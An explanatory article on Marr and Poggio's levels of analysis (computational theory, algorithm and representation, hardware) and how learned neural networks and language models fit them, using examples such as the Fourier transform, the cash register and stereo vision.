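# Levels of understanding for information-processing systems: hardware, algorithm, computational theory and learning

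## Why one system needs more than one explanation

Levels of understanding, or levels of analysis, are distinct kinds of explanation for the same information-processing system. Such a system is anything, natural or built, that people can usefully describe as taking in information and producing information as output: a pocket calculator, a fly's visual system, a program that translates French. David Marr, at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), and Tomaso Poggio, then at the Max Planck Institute for Biological Cybernetics in Tübingen, developed the idea in the 1970s to study vision. They held that such a system needs separate explanations of what it computes and why, what procedure it uses, and what physical parts carry out that procedure. This became a standard framework in cognitive science and neuroscience, though machines that learn from examples fit it less easily.

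Marr (1976), in *From Computational Theory to Psychology and Neurophysiology*, illustrated the idea with the Fourier transform, a piece of mathematics that takes a signal apart into pure waves. Suppose we have N measurements of a sound, x(0) to x(N − 1), at equal intervals. For each whole number k the transform yields

X(k) = Σ x(n) · e^(−2πikn/N), with the sum running over n from 0 to N − 1.

X(k) is a complex number. Its size measures the strength of the wave that completes k cycles over the recording, and its angle gives the point in the cycle at which that wave starts. This description is part of the computational theory, which explains what a system computes and why that computation suits the task, but does not specify how to calculate the numbers.

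Computing the formula directly takes N multiplications for each of N outputs, or N² in all. The fast Fourier transform, which James Cooley and John Tukey published in 1965, computes the same outputs in fewer steps. It separates the even-numbered measurements from the odd-numbered ones and transforms each half separately, which gives E(k) and O(k). Then X(k) = E(k) + e^(−2πik/N) · O(k), and X(k + N/2) is the same expression with a minus sign in place of the plus, so each half-length result is used for two outputs. Repeating the split down to single measurements reduces the work to roughly N log₂ N steps. For 1,024 measurements, that is about ten thousand steps instead of about a million.

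The optical method needs no arithmetic. An experimenter puts a photographic transparency in a laser beam, with a lens behind it. Fine detail in the picture sends light off at large angles and coarse detail at small ones, and the lens focuses all the light leaving at one angle to one point. The light in the lens's focal plane forms the two-dimensional Fourier transform of the picture all at once, and a photographic plate can record its brightness.

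Marr counted both methods as algorithms, the step-by-step procedures by which a system carries out its computation. The first is serial and the second parallel. The methods also differ in representation, the form in which a system encodes its inputs, outputs and intermediate results. The first uses binary digits in a memory, and the second uses light and dark across a plate. They also need different hardware, the physical parts that carry out the algorithm. Marr observed that the choice between them depends on whether one has fast adders and multipliers or a laser and photographic plates.

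The question "how does it work?" has several correct answers, and which one helps depends on what puzzles the person asking. Someone who wonders why a steady organ note comes out as a row of evenly spaced spikes needs the mathematics of periodic signals and doesn't need to know about chips or lenses. Someone who wonders why a recording twice as long takes about twice the computing time rather than four times needs the algorithm. Someone who wonders why the pattern in the focal plane is faint needs to examine the hardware, in this case the laser.

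Sejnowski, Koch and Churchland (1988), in *Computational Neuroscience*, used the slide rule as an example. In mechanical terms, the user lines up certain marks, moves the slider and reads off a result. This explanation is true, but someone who knew only this would not know why the result is a product. It is a product because the marks correspond to logarithms, and adding the logarithms of two numbers amounts to multiplying the numbers.

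### What recordings from single neurons left out

Around 1970, brain scientists had some reason to think that describing single nerve cells would be enough to explain the brain. Marr (1982) recounted why in *The Philosophy and the Approach*, the opening chapter of a book on vision. Better amplifiers had made it possible to record from one nerve cell at a time. In 1953 Horace Barlow found cells in the frog's retina that respond most vigorously to a small black disc moving rapidly to and fro. The same disc makes an intact frog turn, jump and snap, so the cells looked like "bug detectors". By 1972 Barlow had stated as a principle that a description of what each nerve cell passes on to others, and how it responds to them, is complete enough for understanding what the nervous system does. In the same year another group reported cells deep in the visual pathway that respond to hands.

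Marr had shared the excitement. His 1969 theory of the cerebellum treated it as a device for memorising motor skills, in which each of 15 million Purkinje cells could learn more than 200 patterns. Even if the theory was right, it disappointed him because it did not help anyone program a mechanical arm. It implied that such an arm would at some point need a very large and simple memory, but did not explain why or what the memory should hold. He thought the hand detectors left physiologists in the same position. If they knew how the brain detects edges or hands, they should be able to program a computer to do it, but finding a hand detector had not enabled anyone to do so. Near the end of *Vision*, Marr (1982) compared studying neurons alone to trying to understand flight from feathers without aerodynamics.

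Part of this argument against Barlow rests on an impression that the field was losing momentum, since the 1970s brought no equally dramatic discoveries and the leaders of the previous decade were busy with other things. But the slowdown may have had another cause. Sejnowski and colleagues thought that methods for studying single neurons could not reveal the properties of networks at all, and called for techniques that would record from many cells together. In their view physiologists needed more recordings, whereas Marr thought they needed to ask another kind of question. The mechanical arm is stronger evidence for Marr, because an engineer could not have learned what the arm's memory was for from more recordings of the same sort.

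### From the fly to the three levels

Poggio came to this question by studying flies in Tübingen with the physicist Werner Reichardt. Reichardt had chosen the fly because its brain has about a million neurons, halfway on a logarithmic scale between a single-celled organism and a human being. As Poggio and Geiger (2011) described in *Werner Reichardt*, the group held a fly fixed in a flight simulator, measured the torque it produced as it tried to turn, and used that torque to move the visual scene around it. Flies steer towards small dark objects, and Reichardt and Poggio wrote equations for this behaviour that could approximately predict the free-flight path of a male chasing another fly. Poggio and Reichardt (1976), in *Visual control of orientation behaviour in the fly*, inferred from these equations that the nerve cells between eye and flight muscle must perform two main computations,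 one to extract movement and one to extract position.

For movement an algorithm was already on the table. Reichardt and Bernhard Hassenstein had worked it out from experiments on a beetle. Take two light sensors that look at neighbouring points, delay the signal of the first by a time τ, multiply it by the signal of the second, and average over time. Do the same with the roles exchanged, and subtract:

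R = ⟨x₁(t − τ) · x₂(t)⟩ − ⟨x₁(t) · x₂(t − τ)⟩

When an edge passes the first sensor and then the second, the delayed signal from the first coincides with the fresh signal from the second, so the first product is large and R is positive. Motion in the opposite direction makes R negative. Work on the circuits came last, after 1977, when the group proposed a wiring scheme for telling an object from its background by relative motion. Later recordings from inside motion-sensitive cells were broadly consistent with the scheme's outline.

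Poggio (2012), in *The Levels of Understanding framework, revised*, traced the levels to a 1976 paper by Reichardt and Poggio on how flies use vision to orient themselves, which distinguished cells and circuits, algorithms, and behaviour. In the spring of that year Poggio and Marr discussed the scheme at length. Marr insisted on replacing behaviour with computation, and Poggio agreed. An equation for behaviour gives the fly's torque when a dark stripe is at a given angle, but an account of the computation must also explain what problem the fly's visual system solves by responding that way.

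Marr and Poggio (1976), in *From Understanding Computation to Understanding Neural Circuitry*, which came out in print in 1977, listed four "nearly independent" levels of description:

1. the nature of the computation;
2. the algorithms that implement it;
3. the particular mechanisms to which one commits an algorithm;
4. the hardware that realises those mechanisms.

Marr's working paper from the same summer gave examples of the lower two levels, with adders, multipliers and memories as mechanisms and transistors, diodes, neurons and synapses as hardware.

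The number of levels has varied. In *Representing Visual Information*, Marr (1977) used two, one for what a system computes and why and the other for how, and likened them to Noam Chomsky's distinction between competence and performance in language. *Marr's Approach to Vision* (Poggio, 1981), an outline published after Marr's death in 1980, used the three that became famous with Marr's book a year later: computational theory, algorithm and implementation. Mechanisms and components, previously separate levels, were now a single bottom level. Poggio added that the three levels were "not hard and fast divisions", and that what matters is that a set of explanations covers the whole range.

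In 1976 Marr called the top level both the most neglected and the most important, whereas in 1981 Poggio said he emphasized it only because it had been neglected. Neither claimed to have invented the general idea. Poggio's outline credits Herbert Simon and Leon Harmon with a similar view, and Poggio and Geiger credit Reichardt with studying brains this way.

### Levels of explanation and levels of size

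Neuroscientists also use "level" to describe how smaller parts make up larger ones. Molecules make up synapses, cells make up circuits, and circuits make up whole sensory systems. Sejnowski and colleagues called these levels of organisation, and pointed out that a level can have properties that none of its parts has alone, such as a rhythm produced by a circuit but not by any single cell in it. A higher level of organisation is larger than the lower ones and contains them. An algorithm and the hardware that runs it are instead two descriptions of the same machine. The fast Fourier transform, for example, is no larger than the chip that runs it and does not have transistors as parts.

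One can therefore ask all of Marr's questions about a system of any size. The beetle's motion detector, which needs as few as two light sensors, has a computation (finding the direction of motion), an algorithm (delay, multiply, average, subtract) and hardware. The visual system as a whole also has all three.

Marr's favourite comparison slightly blurs the difference between levels of scale and levels of description. He wrote that nobody describes heat with a separate wave equation for every particle; physicists describe it at its own level and then try to show that the two accounts agree. But heat differs from the motion of a particle in scale as well as in the kind of description it needs. The earlier scheme for the fly also mixed the two, since it ran from the behaviour of a whole animal down to single cells. When Marr replaced behaviour with computation, the top level no longer depended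 on size.

### Networks that learn

People wrote the vision programs at MIT step by step, but an artificial neural network comes about differently. It is a mathematical function made of many simple units, loosely modeled on nerve cells. Each unit multiplies its inputs by weights, adds up the results and passes the total through a fixed curve: y = f(w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b). The weights are adjustable numbers that set how strongly one unit affects another. In the layered networks that Sejnowski and colleagues described, a pattern of activity enters at an input layer, and each later layer transforms the output of the one before. The number of layers and units and the connections between them make up the architecture, which stays fixed. The same architecture may tell cats from dogs with one set of weights and read handwriting with another.

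Engineers set the weights through training rather than by hand. They collect training data, which are examples of inputs, often with the desired outputs. They also choose a training objective, the quantity that training should reduce or increase, such as the size of the error. Gradient descent then calculates, for each weight, how the error would change if that weight rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step in the direction that lowers the error. In symbols, w becomes w − η · ∂L/∂w, where L is the error and η controls the step size.

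A network with one weight can illustrate this. Its output is w · x, and its training data is a single example with input 2 and desired output 6. The error is the squared difference between the actual and desired outputs. If w starts at 1, the output is 2, the error is 16 and the slope of the error is −16. With η = 0.05, the first step raises w to 1.8 and reduces the error to 5.76. The second raises w to 2.28 and reduces the error to about 2.07. After enough steps, w settles at 3. The network now triples its input, though no one programmed that rule. Adding four would have fitted the example equally well, but the network learned to triple because its architecture can only multiply the input by a weight.

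A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or a piece of one). Its basic training objective is to minimize −log p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next in the training text. To generate text, a program picks a token according to these probabilities, appends it to the text and runs the network again. Developers usually train the model further, for instance on examples of good answers, so that it follows instructions. Large models have many billions of weights.

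The training recipe consists of the architecture, data, training objective and learning rule (gradient descent, in the cases above). Training produces a trained network with fixed weights, and the representations, algorithms and knowledge in those weights are its learned content. Anyone can read off the learned content of the network with one weight, because it is the number 3. But an engineer can print out every weight of a large language model and still not see how it does what it does. Such a system is opaque, meaning that people cannot grasp its relevant workings even with full access to its parts.

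Marr argued that anyone who knew how the brain detects an edge could program a machine to detect one, so physiologists who could not write the program did not yet know. The converse does not hold, because people can build a machine that learns a skill without knowing how the skill is performed. Poggio noted this in 2012 when he proposed adding learning to the levels. An engineer might know exactly how to produce a network that recognises faces, yet have no idea what procedure the network follows. This leaves open whether the engineer has explained the network or only how to produce it.

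## Computational theory: what is computed and why

Marr held that a computational theory must explain both what a system computes and why. The theorist has to describe the system's performance as a mapping from one kind of information to another, define the properties of that mapping exactly, and demonstrate that it suits the task.

Marr's comparison with bird flight explains why he put so much weight on this level. The structure of feathers and the different shapes of wings make sense only once we understand aerodynamics. Marr thought the retina posed the same problem. Physiologists could trace the wiring to explain how a retinal cell comes to respond to a small round patch of the image, with light at the centre and light in the surrounding ring having opposite effects. But to explain why the patch is round and why the two zones have the shapes they do, they needed the mathematics of detecting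 sharp changes in an image.

### The cash register

Marr's simplest case is the cash register in a supermarket. It does addition, which maps a pair of numbers to a single number, for example (3, 4) to 7. Addition has the same properties whether the numbers are written in Arabic, binary or Roman numerals, and whatever procedure is used to add them. Describing those properties answers the question of what the cash register computes.

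Marr used rules that shoppers find fair to derive why a cash register should add prices rather than multiply them or charge only for the most expensive item. Here a ∘ b is the result of whatever operation the register applies to prices a and b.

1. Buying nothing costs nothing, and buying nothing along with an item costs the same as the item: a ∘ 0 = a.
2. The order in which the cashier takes the goods does not matter: a ∘ b = b ∘ a.
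3. Shoppers can split the goods into piles and pay for each pile separately without changing the total: (a ∘ b) ∘ c = a ∘ (b ∘ c).
4. A refund cancels a purchase: a ∘ (−a) = 0.

Multiplication breaks the first rule, since 3 × 0 is 0 and an item bought with nothing else would be free. Charging only for the most expensive item satisfies the first three rules for ordinary prices but breaks the fourth, because the larger of 3 and −3 is 3 and a shopper who returned the item would still owe its price.

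Marr called it a theorem that these rules define addition. As pure algebra, however, they also allow other operations. For example, ∛(a³ + b³) obeys all four rules, yet it would charge about 4.50 for items priced at 3 and 4. The third rule in its everyday form excludes this operation. A shopper who pays for the two items separately puts 3 and then 4 in the till, which then holds 7, so a single bill for both must also come to 7. The register has to add because money in a till adds, which is a fact about where the register is used.

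Suppose someone records every pair of prices and the resulting bill. This table fully specifies what the register computes, and anyone who has it can predict every bill. But it doesn't explain why a shop would want these bills rather than others, or distinguish correct bills from faulty ones. If a worn gear makes the register print 5 for items priced at 3 and 4, the table will list 5 for that pair, and we need the rules of fair shopping to know that it is a mistake. Marr similarly complained that early artificial intelligence researchers treated a program that performed a task as a theory of the task. Often they had to run the program to find out whether it would handle a new case.

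### Depth from two eyes

Shoppers can state the rules of fair billing, but nobody can say by introspection how they see depth, so the theorist has to discover the rules. Our two eyes view a scene from slightly different places, so an object's position differs a little between the two images. This difference, the disparity, depends on how far away the object is. Trigonometry is enough to calculate distance from disparity. The difficulty is finding which point in one image matches which point in the other.

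In 1960 the vision researcher Bela Julesz found a way to isolate this problem. He had a computer fill a grid with random black and white squares for the left eye. For the right eye he copied the grid, shifted a central block slightly to one side and filled the gap with new random squares. Each grid alone looks like noise, but when each eye sees its own grid, the central block appears to float in front of the background. People can therefore match the two images without recognising any object in them.

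Marr and Poggio (1976), in *Cooperative Computation of Stereo Disparity*, illustrated how little the two eyes' images alone determine what matches what. Suppose each eye sees a row of four identical dots. Any dot in one row could match any dot in the other, which makes 16 possible pairs, but people see only the four that match the dots in order, leftmost with leftmost and so on. The dots then appear side by side at about the same distance. Matching them in reverse order, leftmost with rightmost and so on, fits the images equally well, but nobody sees the result, which would be four dots in a line running away from the viewer. Marr thought the brain might well do something like matching the two rows as wholes before matching the dots, but he pointed out that this is only a mechanism, and that one still has to explain why it should give the right answer.

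Marr and Poggio found the explanation in two facts about the world. A point on a physical surface is in only one place at a time. And matter holds together in objects whose surfaces are mostly smooth compared with their distance from the viewer. Each fact yields a constraint on matching:

- **Uniqueness:** each mark in one image matches at most one mark in the other.
- **Continuity:** disparity changes smoothly almost everywhere, because the edges of objects take up only a small part of an image.

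Marr's book adds a compatibility rule, under which two marks can match only if the same physical marking could have produced both. For the rows of dots, both pairings satisfy the uniqueness rule, but continuity favours the one that people see.

The uniqueness constraint applies to edges and markings, not to raw brightness. When a goldfish swims in a bowl, a single point of the image may mix light from the fish with light from the glass, so that point has no one position in space. Marr faulted several rival models for allowing only one surface in any direction from the viewer. Someone looking into a shallow lake sees both the water's surface and the bottom, although any particular mark lies on one or the other.

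Marr proved that the constraints are enough to determine the answer in a simplified world of white surfaces with black dots. Suppose dots fill a fraction v of the positions in each image. At the correct disparity, every dot lines up with its counterpart, so a fraction v of the positions hold a match. At a wrong disparity, dots line up only by chance, so the fraction is v². If v is 0.1, a patch of 1,000 positions holds about 100 matches at the correct disparity and about 10 at any wrong one. Continuity ensures that the whole patch has roughly one disparity, so these totals can be compared, and uniqueness then rules out the chance matches. The proof requires a patch large enough for the two totals to differ clearly, and v must be at least about 2 per cent.

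The proof completes the theory, which now covers both what the system computes and why. The system assigns disparities that satisfy the constraints because, in a world like ours, those disparities are the true ones. Poggio observed that many problems in vision have no definite answer unless one assumes general facts like these. The facts must be general to be useful. A program from the 1970s found a telephone in a picture by using the knowledge that desks have telephones and that telephones are black, but that knowledge doesn't help interpret other scenes, such as a forest.

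Human vision does not strictly follow this theory. Marr allowed one exception to uniqueness, when two markings line up for one eye but not for the other. *Cortical Computation of Stereo Disparity* describes others, including surfaces that people see in depth although only one eye registers them. A mark that only one eye sees has no partner, so no theory of matching can give it a depth. These cases do not contradict the two facts about surfaces, but they show that the brain also solves a problem Marr and Poggio did not pose, which is how to assign depth to something only one eye sees.

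### Neighbouring ideas

Marr distinguished a computational theory from a description of behaviour, however accurate, and this distinction still causes disputes. Psychologists who study reading measure how unexpected a word is by its surprisal, −log p, the same quantity that training reduces in a language model. They now usually take the probabilities from language models. Surprisal predicts how long readers spend on a word, and many researchers regard it as a computational-level theory of reading. Buxó-Lugo, De Santo and colleagues (2026), in *surprisal is Not a Theory*, object that a good prediction does not explain what readers compute or why. They compared three small language models and found that the final probabilities of two of them, GPT-2 and Pythia, correlated at 0.92. Yet GPT-2's probabilities for likely words changed sharply at its last layer, whereas Pythia's rose gradually across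 layers.

That finding is weaker evidence than it looks, because Marr's top level allows systems to reach the same answers by different routes. Another of their examples is stronger. A popular collection of reading times was released with the times misaligned by one word, yet surprisal still fitted the data well. Readers slow down on the word after a difficult one, which may explain part of the fit. Still, researchers with a theory of why a particular word takes effort might have noticed that the times belonged to the neighbouring word.

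Noam Chomsky's notion of competence, what a speaker knows about a language, comes closer. Marr counted Chomsky's grammar as a true computational theory, since it specifies how an English sentence breaks down into parts but not how anyone works this out. Terry Winograd, who wrote language programs, had criticised it because it could not run on a computer. Marr answered that finding an algorithm is a separate job. But a grammar gives only the "what", since one can state it in full without arguing that its rules suit a task better than others would. Marr suspected that some of its odder restrictions came from limits on the brain's processing power, in which case the reason for them lies at a lower level. Chomsky's contrasting term, performance, does not quite match Marr's lower levels either, because it includes accidents such as breaking off mid-sentence.

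Allen Newell, one of the founders of artificial intelligence, proposed a "knowledge level" at which one treats a system as an agent with goals and knowledge and assumes that it will choose actions it knows will serve its goals. This works well for predicting that a chess player will save her queen, but it is less useful for stereo vision, where the theorist needs an exact relation between two images and a set of depths, and the system does not choose actions.

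The philosopher Daniel Dennett distinguished several stances for predicting what something will do. From the design stance, one expects an alarm clock set for seven to ring at seven because its makers built it to. From the intentional stance, one ascribes beliefs and desires and works out what a rational agent would do. From the design stance, one assumes that the device does its job, whereas a computational theory has to show that the function does the job. According to Shagrir and Bechtel, in *Marr's Computational Level and Delineating Phenomena*, Dennett equated Marr's top level with the intentional stance and found the word "computational" misleading. Shagrir and Bechtel think that equating the two would make the level trivial. Physiologists knew that some cells respond to light and others to oriented lines long before anyone had a computational theory of vision.

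### What the level specifies

Philosophers also disagree about what belongs in a computational theory. Shagrir and Bechtel report that many take it to state only the task, such as getting from light intensities to the edges of objects, and think the explanation comes from the algorithm. Frances Egan holds that it specifies a mathematical function and that this function is explanatory. Her standard example is Marr's account of the retina. The retina computes ∇²G ∗ I, where I is the brightness at each point of the image and G is a bell-shaped filter. This means that it blurs the image with G and then takes the second derivative, which measures how fast the slope of the brightness is changing. Where the result crosses zero, brightness is changing steeply. The function is not specific to light or vision and could also process sound.

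Egan (2017), in *Function-Theoretic Explanation and the Search for Neural Mechanisms*, argued for this view using the control of eye movements, among other cases. People can hold their eyes still in almost any position for twenty seconds or more, even in complete darkness. Sebastian Seung and colleagues proposed that a network in the brainstem receives brief signals of eye velocity and integrates them, in the mathematical sense, to keep a record of eye position. Once we recognise this, we can make sense of a scattered collection of inputs and outputs, and predict the output for inputs that nobody has tried, which we could not do from a table of past observations. Because mathematicians understood integration long before anyone applied it to the brain, we can give this explanation before we know the details of the cells.

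Shagrir and Bechtel accept that the function is the "what" of a computational theory, but insist that the theory must also give the "why". They cite Marr's warning about the places where the filtered image crosses zero: "We have no right to call these edges" until someone gives the reason. The reason is a fact about the world outside the head. Steep changes of brightness that coincide at several degrees of blurring usually come from something physical, such as the boundary of an object or a shadow. *Marr on Computational-Level Theories* proposes a general form for such reasons, which is that a function suits its task when the relation between the cells resembles the relation between the things they represent. For example, eye position is the integral of eye velocity, so a network that integrates velocity will keep an accurate record of position.

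Egan agrees with Shagrir and Bechtel that a function explains seeing only together with facts about the environment. For example, Shimon Ullman showed how to recover the three-dimensional shape of a moving object from three views of four points on it. The method works because most objects are rigid, and it would fail if they changed shape as they moved. The two sides still disagree about whether such facts are part of the computational theory or a supplement to it. Shagrir and Bechtel's reading of Marr is better supported, since his theory of stereo vision consists largely of an argument from the properties of surfaces.

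Shagrir, in *On Egan's Conception of Computation*, went further and argued that what a system's states represent helps to determine which function it computes. For example, a circuit whose output voltage is high only when both input voltages are high computes AND if high voltage stands for 1 and low for 0, but OR if high stands for 0 and low for 1. Egan counts a system as an adder if some mapping from its physical states to numbers makes the states behave like sums. By a test of that kind, the circuit computes both functions. To tell which one matters, one has to look at what the circuit is connected to.

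Rumana's *Explaining Mechanism-Task Fit in Neuroscience* draws on Shagrir and Bechtel's work but gives a different account of the "why". In Rumana's view, a mechanism fits its task because it satisfies the task's constraints, and it need not resemble anything in the world. This describes the cash register and stereo vision well, since Marr reasons in both from constraints to the function that meets them. An account based on resemblance suits the eye-movement network better, and Marr's examples may not share a single form.

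### Systems that fall short of the ideal

Some researchers, including Griffiths, Lake and colleagues (2025) in *Whither symbols in the era of advanced neural networks?*, define the top level by the abstract problem a system solves and the ideal solution to it, which the algorithm then approximates. This assumes that the system has a well-defined problem and handles it well. Evolution guarantees neither, because it keeps whatever works well enough. Some problems may also have no neat theory.

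Marr noted that a fly's tracking system can intercept another fly a few inches away because its built-in settings are fixed for a target of that size at that distance. The fly will also chase a falling leaf, or an elephant a hundred yards away, and miss. It has energy to spare, so these mistakes do it little harm. Human vision compensates for changes in lighting but not for the bending of light by water, so a straight stick looks bent when it is half underwater. Marr wondered whether a heron, which has to strike at fish from above, might see the stick correctly.

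A system can depart somewhat from an ideal computation and still be described by it, but there may be no general rule for how far. *Marr's Three Levels* compares two adding machines. We can safely call the first an adder because it makes errors only when the numbers become enormous, but the second is hardly an adder because it makes errors whenever the result goes above 7.

But even the second machine is easier to understand for someone who knows addition. That person can see which answers are wrong and that the errors start at 8, the first number that needs four binary digits. They can then guess that the machine has room for only three. Ideal solutions help us study people in the same way. English grammar permits "The key the man the police followed dropped was brass", yet most readers stumble over it. Griffiths and colleagues mention the argument that such failures come from limited memory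 and not from the rules of the language. Similarly, in stereo vision, people who keep their eyes still can fuse the two images only for disparities of up to roughly 0.1 to 0.3 degrees. The two facts about surfaces don't imply this limit, so its cause must lie in the algorithm or the hardware.

This defence has a weakness, because a theorist can always redefine the problem until the system solves it perfectly. If the fly's task is to catch nearby flies, then chasing leaves no longer counts against it. That revision is reasonable, since male flies do chase other flies. But a theorist who adds a new clause for every error will end up with a table of behaviour again. To avoid this, the theorist needs evidence about the task beyond the system's successes and failures. Shagrir and Bechtel think that Marr underestimated how much experimental work this takes, and that scientists often revise their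 idea of what a mechanism does while studying it. For example, early biochemical geneticists set out to explain how genes produce visible traits, but in 1941 George Beadle and Edward Tatum concluded from their experiments that the function of genes is to produce enzymes.

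## Algorithm, representation and hardware, and how far the levels are independent

Someone who knows what a cash register computes, and why, still needs a representation and an algorithm to add 47 and 38. The representation is a way of writing the numbers down, and the algorithm is a procedure for combining the written numbers. Marr put both at the same level because the choice of one limits the choice of the other.

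In Arabic numerals a digit's value depends on its position, so people can add column by column from the right. To add 47 and 38, they add 7 and 8 to get 15, write 5 and carry 1. Then they add 4, 3 and the carried 1 to get 8, so the answer is 85. They have to know the sum of any two single digits by heart. Binary numerals also have columns, worth 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on, and the same procedure works on them. In binary, 47 is 101111, 38 is 100110 and their sum is 1010101. The person adding needs to know far fewer sums but has to work through six columns instead of two.

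Roman numerals need a different procedure. To add XLVII and XXXVIII, one can write XL as XXXX and pool the letters, which gives seven Xs, two Vs and five Is. Five Is make a V, two Vs make an X and five Xs make an L, so the total is LXXXV. This requires only rules for exchanging letters, not a table of sums. It would fail on Arabic numerals, because pooling the digits of 47 and 38 would remove the information about which ones stood for tens. Column addition and long multiplication fail on Roman numerals because the letters do not line up in columns.

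A representation usually leaves some choice of algorithm. With Arabic numerals, one can also start from the left, add 40 and 30, add 7 and 8, and then add 70 and 15.

The hardware may be a clerk with a pencil, the wheels of a mechanical till or the transistors of a chip, and it affects which representation is convenient. Most electronic circuits use binary because it is easier to build a part that reliably distinguishes two voltages than one that distinguishes ten.

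### The cooperative stereo algorithm

Stereo vision shows the same three things in a harder case. In 1976 Marr and Poggio devised an algorithm that looks for matches satisfying their rules of uniqueness and continuity. They called it cooperative because many local steps together produce an orderly result across the whole image.

For a single row of the image, the representation is a grid with the left eye's marks listed down one side and the right eye's marks along the top. Each cell stands for one possible match and is either on (1) or off (0). The cells in a grid row are the possible matches for one left-eye mark, and the cells in a column are the possible matches for one right-eye mark. These rows and columns correspond to lines of sight from the two eyes. Cells on the same diagonal have the same disparity.

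Each active cell inhibits the other cells in its row and column, since at most one of those matches can be right. It supports nearby cells on its own diagonal, since neighbouring points usually have similar disparities. For a whole image, the diagonals become flat layers, one for each disparity, and support comes from a small disc of cells around each cell in its layer. All the cells update together, round after round, by the rule

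Cₙ₊₁(x, y, d) = σ[ S − ε · O + C₀(x, y, d) ]

Here Cₙ(x, y, d) is the state of the cell at position (x, y) with disparity d after n rounds. S is the number of active cells in the cell's supporting neighbourhood, and O is the number of other active cells on its two lines of sight. The constant ε sets the strength of inhibition. C₀ is the starting state, which is 1 if both images have a mark at the relevant places and 0 otherwise. The function σ gives 1 if the total reaches a threshold θ and 0 otherwise.

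The previous section's example of four identical dots is small enough to work through by hand. There are sixteen cells, one for each possible match, and all of them start on. Let ε be ½ and θ be 1, and let support reach two cells in each direction along a diagonal. Each line of the table represents one left-eye dot, and the four symbols in each group represent its possible partners in the right eye, from left to right.

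| Left-eye dot | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ○ | ● ○ ○ ● | ● ○ ○ ○ |
| 2 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ● ○ ○ | ○ ● ○ ○ | ○ ● ○ ○ |
| 3 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ● ○ | ○ ○ ● ○ |
| 4 | ● ● ● ● | ○ ○ ○ ○ | ● ○ ○ ● | ○ ○ ○ ● |

In round 1 every cell has six active competitors, three in its row and three in its column, so inhibition takes 3 off each total. The cell that pairs dot 2 with dot 2 has three active neighbours on its diagonal, so its total is 3 − 3 + 1 = 1, which just reaches the threshold. The cell that pairs dot 3 with dot 3 has the same total. Every other cell has at most two such neighbours, so its total is 0 or less and it switches off.

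In round 2 the two remaining cells support the ends of their diagonal, which turn back on with totals of 2 − 0 + 1 = 3. Two wrong matches, dot 1 with dot 4 and dot 4 with dot 1, also turn back on, because they have no active competitors and their totals are 0 − 0 + 1 = 1. In round 3 each wrong match has two active competitors and drops to 0 − 1 + 1 = 0. The correct matches at the ends receive the same inhibition but stay on because they have two supporting neighbours. After that nothing changes, and the active cells give the matches that people see.

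For random-dot images, Marr and Poggio used seven layers, with disparities from −3 to +3, a disc five cells across, ε = 2 and θ = 3. One pair of images hid a stack of squares at different depths, like an upside-down wedding cake. The active cells formed a jumble at first, but the steps were clear by the fourteenth round. Dots filled half the positions in that pair, but the algorithm also worked, more slowly, when they filled less than a tenth. At 5 per cent, the threshold had to vary with the number of active cells. The network then assigned depths even to areas without dots.

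In another of their tests, the network behaved more like human vision. They made a square in which all the dots matched at the edges, fewer and fewer matched towards the middle, and none matched at the centre. People see the centre shimmer, and the network's cells at the centre never settled.

Earlier programs for matching aerial photographs and similar images compared patches of a fixed size, and they failed partly because no single size suits every part of a picture. The cooperative algorithm does not need a patch size chosen in advance. But its inputs in these tests were only the positions of white squares. To use it on a photograph, a program would first have to find the edges and markings to match, which was also a difficult problem.

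### Another algorithm for the same task

Almost from the start, Marr had doubts about the algorithm as a model of human vision. He wrote in 1976 that even if it turned out to be false, it would still show what a theory of vision should look like. *A computational theory of human stereo vision* (Marr and Poggio, 1979) kept the two constraints but proposed a different algorithm.

One of their reasons was that a cooperative algorithm can in principle match a random-dot image without eye movements, but experiments suggested that people rely on eye movements. The cooperative models also did not explain how some people can fuse two images when one is 15 per cent larger than the other, or how people can fuse a sharp image with a badly blurred one. And when people keep their eyes still, they fuse such a small range of disparities that few false matches could arise for a cooperative process to remove.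 Finally, nobody had shown that any of the cooperative models worked on natural images.

The new algorithm has five steps:

1. Filter each image with bar-shaped masks of four sizes and various orientations.
2. Find the places where the filtered image crosses zero, and the ends of lines and edges.
3. Match these between the two eyes, separately for each mask size and orientation, but only for disparities up to about the width of the mask's central part.
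4. Use the matches from wide masks to turn the eyes inwards or outwards, which brings the remaining disparities within reach of narrower masks.
5. Store the depths found in a memory, which Marr called the 2½-D sketch.

False matches become more common when a system has to cover a wide range of disparities in fine detail. Narrow masks measure disparity finely but only over a small range, so wide masks are needed to cover larger disparities coarsely. At the centre of gaze, the central parts of the masks measure from about 3 to 12 minutes of arc, where a minute is a sixtieth of a degree. The widest mask can roughly match an edge with a disparity of 10 minutes, which is too large for the narrowest mask. The eyes then turn until less than 3 minutes of disparity remains, which the narrowest mask can measure.

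The two algorithms also explain one experimental result differently. Derek Fender and Julesz had found that once people have fused two images, an experimenter can pull the images some distance apart before the fusion breaks. In the cooperative network this happens because cells that are already on keep supporting one another, whereas in the later algorithm the memory holds the depths, so the matching process needs no such feedback. Marr and Poggio suggested measuring the range of fusable disparities under various conditions to find out whether human matching is cooperative.

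This history supports the idea that the levels can be separated, because Marr and Poggio replaced the algorithm without changing the reasons for their constraints. The two algorithms share a task and a set of constraints, but they do not compute quite the same function. They should give different results for an enlarged or blurred image, and the later one depends on where the eyes have been pointing. Researchers who say that two algorithms perform "the same computation" often mean only a similarly loose match.

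### The case for independence

In 1976 Marr described the levels as "only loosely related". One reason is that many algorithms can compute the same function. Insertion sort and quicksort, for example, both put a list of names in alphabetical order. Insertion sort takes each name in turn and places it among those already in order. Quicksort picks one name, divides the rest into those that come before it and those that come after, and does the same to each group. The same algorithm can also run on many different machines, which philosophers call multiple realisation. People still play *Donkey Kong* on laptops that contain none of the original chips, because a program can reproduce what those chips did.

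Distinguishing the levels can also keep scientists from looking for an explanation at the wrong level, which Marr thought they often did. Biophysics is the main explanation for after-images, the patches of colour that remain after one stares at something bright. The Necker cube is a line drawing of a cube that seems to flip between two orientations, mainly because of how the visual system interprets an ambiguous picture. Studying how light affects pigments in the eye would do little to explain this flipping.

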